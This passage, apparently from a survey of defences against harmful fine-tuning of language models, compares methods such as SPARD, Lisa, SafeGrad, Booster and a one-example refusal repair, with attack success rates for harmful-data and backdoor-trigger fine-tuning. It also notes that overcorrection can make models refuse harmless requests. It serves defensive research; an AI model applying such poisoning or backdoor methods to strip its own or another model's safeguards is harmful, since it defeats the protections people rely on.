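SPARD would prefer two distinct examples with q = 0.90 and s = 0.5, which score 0.14, to two near-duplicates with q = 0.95 and s = 0.99, which score 0.009. Choosing only the most relevant examples gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 16.5%, about the same as random choice (15.9%), while the combined rule gave 9.5%.

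Chen and colleagues compared five defences, four of which appear below. They used datasets with 10% harmful examples and averaged the ASR over four sources of harmful data. Their ASR counts any answer that GPT-4o-mini rated above 2 out of 5, so even the original models have a high ASR.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, maths: ASR / accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B, maths: ASR / accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B, science questions: ASR / accuracy |
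|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19.0% / 77.7% | 30.6% / 62.3% | 19.0% / 77.6% |
| None | 87.9% / 86.8% | 91.4% / 72.3% | 40.3% / 83.7% |
| SafeInstr | 73.6% / 86.3% | 82.0% / 72.2% | 41.7% / 84.2% |
| Lisa | 19.1% / 78.5% | 24.2% / 65.0% | 18.8% / 78.9% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% / 85.7% | 71.8% / 64.3% | 20.6% / 83.3% |
| SPARD | 9.5% / 85.8% | 12.1% / 71.2% | 14.5% / 83.3% |

Lisa kept the models safe largely by preventing fine-tuning from changing them much. Qwen's maths accuracy rose by less than one point with Lisa, compared with nine points with ordinary fine-tuning. SPARD kept nearly all of that nine-point gain and made the model safer than the original.

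However, the choice of safe data favoured SPARD. Its pool of safe examples and the attacker's harmful examples came from the same training splits of the same datasets, so the pool could contain a safe answer to the same prompt that the attacker used. Examples that resemble the user's dataset would therefore often counter the attack directly. A provider facing an unfamiliar attack would not have such a pool.

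### Repairing the model with one example

Two earlier methods repair the weights after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA projects the fine-tuned LoRA weights into a subspace associated with safety, and Antidote finds and removes weights that contribute to harmful answers. *Safety at One Shot* instead trains the fine-tuned model further on a single refusal, for ten passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The example pairs a question about bypassing security checks with a two-sentence refusal. A bilevel search selected it from 256 candidates to bring the model as close as possible to the original on harmful prompts while keeping it as close as possible to the fine-tuned version on the user's task.

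Before fine-tuning, the ASR was 1.5% for Llama, 23.6% for Mistral and 12.1% for Qwen. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning and again after the repair. The backdoor results are for prompts that contain the trigger.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4% → 0.0% | 100% → 17.0% | 100% → 10.6% |
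| Backdoor | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
| GSM8K with 100 harmful examples | 93.6% → 0.0% | 97.0% → 17.3% | 96.4% → 10.0% |

The repair changed maths accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. It worked as well after 1,000 harmful examples as after 100, and it removed the backdoor even though the repair example did not contain the trigger. It also worked when the attacker's data included a harmful answer to the same question as the repair example.

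The proposed explanation is that refusals depend on only a few directions in the parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 components accounted for 92% of the squared size of the gradient from one refusal, and that gradient's main directions overlapped heavily with those of the average gradient over the whole candidate set. Training on one refusal therefore changes the model in much the same direction as training on hundreds would. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples restored refusals.

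The repair depends on several conditions:

- The example has to be general. On a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with an ASR of 95.2%, three general refusals lowered it to between 0.0% and 0.3%, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about financial advice at 15.2%.
- The model must have been safe to begin with. Mistral and Qwen went back to roughly their original ASRs, so Mistral still gave harmful answers to about one in six harmful prompts.
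- More examples don't help. Safety hardly improved beyond one, while task performance dropped.
- OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the GPT-4.1 repair used ten. It lowered the ASR from 12.4% to 0.0% after fine-tuning on database queries.

General knowledge and conversation scores did not change, but those tests contain few questions that merely sound dangerous. The paper does not measure needless refusals after the one-example repair. In a related experiment that added the safety direction directly to the weights, too large a correction made the model refuse harmless requests. A test such as XSTest would show whether the one-example repair has a milder version of the same problem.

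*Safety at One Shot* also has one of the few comparisons that cover all three stages. The model is Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on harmless database queries. Time is the GPU time added to ordinary fine-tuning. BackdoorAlign teaches the model to refuse harmful requests when a secret phrase is present, and the provider adds that phrase to every prompt. DirectionAlign resets some of the weights to their original values.

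| Defence | Stage | ASR | Task score | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine | Before | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| BackdoorAlign | During | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| Lisa | During | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Constrained SFT | During | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| STAR-DSS | During | 0.0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| Antidote | After | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
| DirectionAlign | After | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
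| One refusal | After | 0.0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

STAR-DSS was as safe as the one-example repair but took over a hundred times as much extra computation. That comparison did not include a data filter, and neither did the main comparisons for SafeGrad, SPARD and Antibody.

### Why the papers disagree

Each of these comparisons comes from a team promoting its own method, and the competing methods do much worse in them than in their own papers. SafeGrad had an average ASR of 2.9% on Llama-3-8B in its own tests and 71.8% on Llama-3.2-3B in SPARD's. The two setups differed widely. SPARD's tests used a smaller model, a learning rate five times as high and a stricter judge. They also used about 750 harmful examples, equal to a tenth of the GSM8K training set, while SafeGrad's used 100 at the same contamination rate.

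Even the ranking of methods can change from one paper to another. SafeInstr was safer than Lisa in SafeGrad's film-review tests but far less safe in SPARD's maths tests. With the same model, task and 20% contamination, Booster had an attack success rate of 25.5% in the BDS paper and 14.3% in the Antibody paper. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the examples used for safety training, attack and testing overlap in commonly used versions of the data, and they built separate sets to avoid this. The overlap makes a defence look better than it is, because its safety training includes some of the attack examples or test questions.

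Estimates of compute vary too. Lisa added no training time in Antibody's measurements and 9.8% in SPARD's, while in SafeGrad's its GPU memory use multiplied by time was 2.5 times as high. ASR and compute figures from one of these papers are therefore of little use for judging a method in another, and most filters appear in other papers.

### Combining defences

Defences applied at different stages can complement each other. Nguyen and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7B with Booster, fine-tuned it with Lisa, and compared this combination with each method alone at 20% contamination. The table gives the attack success rate and task accuracy.

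| Defence | Film reviews | News topics | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 14.3% / 92.6% | 15.9% / 86.7% | 9.1% / 16.3% |
| Lisa | 22.9% / 92.5% | 20.9% / 84.5% | 5.9% / 9.2% |
| Booster, then Lisa | 2.5% / 91.9% | 1.7% / 83.5% | 1.3% / 12.2% |
| Antibody | 1.5% / 93.6% | 1.2% / 87.3% | 1.2% / 15.1% |

The combination was much safer than either method alone, though less accurate than Booster on all three tasks. It came close to Antibody and was safer on film reviews with Gemma-2-9B, where its attack success rate was 4.1%, compared with 11.3% for Antibody.

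The SEAL experiments described earlier are the best evidence on combining a filter with another defence. Adding safety examples to SEAL's filtered data raised the HEx-PHI win rate by eight points for Llama 3. For Merlinite, the combination was only two points ahead of safety examples alone. Nobody seems to have published a test of a data filter followed by the one-example repair.

### What each stage asks of the provider

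| | Data filter | Before fine-tuning | During fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender must control | The data that goes into training | The safety training | The training procedure | The finished weights, or one more training run |
| Must it inspect the user's data? | Yes, every example | No | Not beyond training on it, though SPARD also compares it with safe data | No |
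| Compute per user | 0.5 to 48 GPU-hours to score the 52,000 Alpaca examples | None for Booster | 8% more time for SPARD and 54% for SafeGrad in the same test | One or two minutes for the one-example repair |
| Effect on the task | Usually small, larger if it removes useful examples | Higher accuracy with Booster in most tests | Small for SPARD, large for Lisa on maths | Almost none for one example, about 7 points for Antidote |
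| As the harmful share rises | A fixed cut-off leaves more harmful examples | Booster weakens | SafeInstr and Lisa weaken, SafeGrad held up to 25% | No change up to 1,000 harmful examples |

A developer who publishes a model's weights controls only its safety training, so hardening is the only one of these defences the developer can apply when other people fine-tune the model. Honest users can run the other defences themselves. Privacy can be a reason to choose repair over filtering, since a hospital that cannot let a provider examine its records one by one could still accept a repair that doesn't use them.

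### Does cheap repair make filtering unnecessary?

For a company that hosts the models it fine-tunes, there is a good case for repairing them afterwards instead of filtering the data. Repair with one refusal example takes a minute or two of computation, doesn't discard useful customer data through false positives, and doesn't depend on the contamination rate, which the company can't know. DataShield's removal tests left the attack success rate (ASR) between 14% and 60%, while the one-example repair returned every model to about its starting level. The experiments and judges were different, but the gap is wide.

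One reason to keep the filter is that the repair restores refusals, which may not address other kinds of harm. In the medical experiment with S-BDS, the harmful replies gave confident diagnoses and drug doses without an examination. Training on a refusal about security checks is unlikely to teach a model to be careful about doses, but a filter with suitable references can remove the careless replies. The same applies to training data that makes a model write insecure code.

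A repaired model has still been trained on the harmful answers. If the data contained dangerous details that the model didn't already know, the repair may teach it to refuse without erasing those details, and a jailbreak could then elicit them. The published tests use plain harmful requests and prompts with a known backdoor trigger, not optimized jailbreaks. *Safety at One Shot* leaves defences against adaptive attackers to future work, so nobody yet knows how hard it is to design data that resists the repair.

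Filtering is also useful outside a single company's service, because many people who train on a filtered public dataset such as SafeTulu would never run a repair. A provider may also want to know which customers upload harmful data, and a repair does not identify them.

On present evidence, the repair is the better first choice for dealing with the loss of refusals on a hosted model, and a filter is worth the extra effort only if it prevents something the repair doesn't fix. Testing this would take four versions of the same model fine-tuned on the same contaminated data, one with no defence, one with a filter, one with the repair and one with both. The tests would need to include jailbreaks and needless refusals as well as plain harmful requests.
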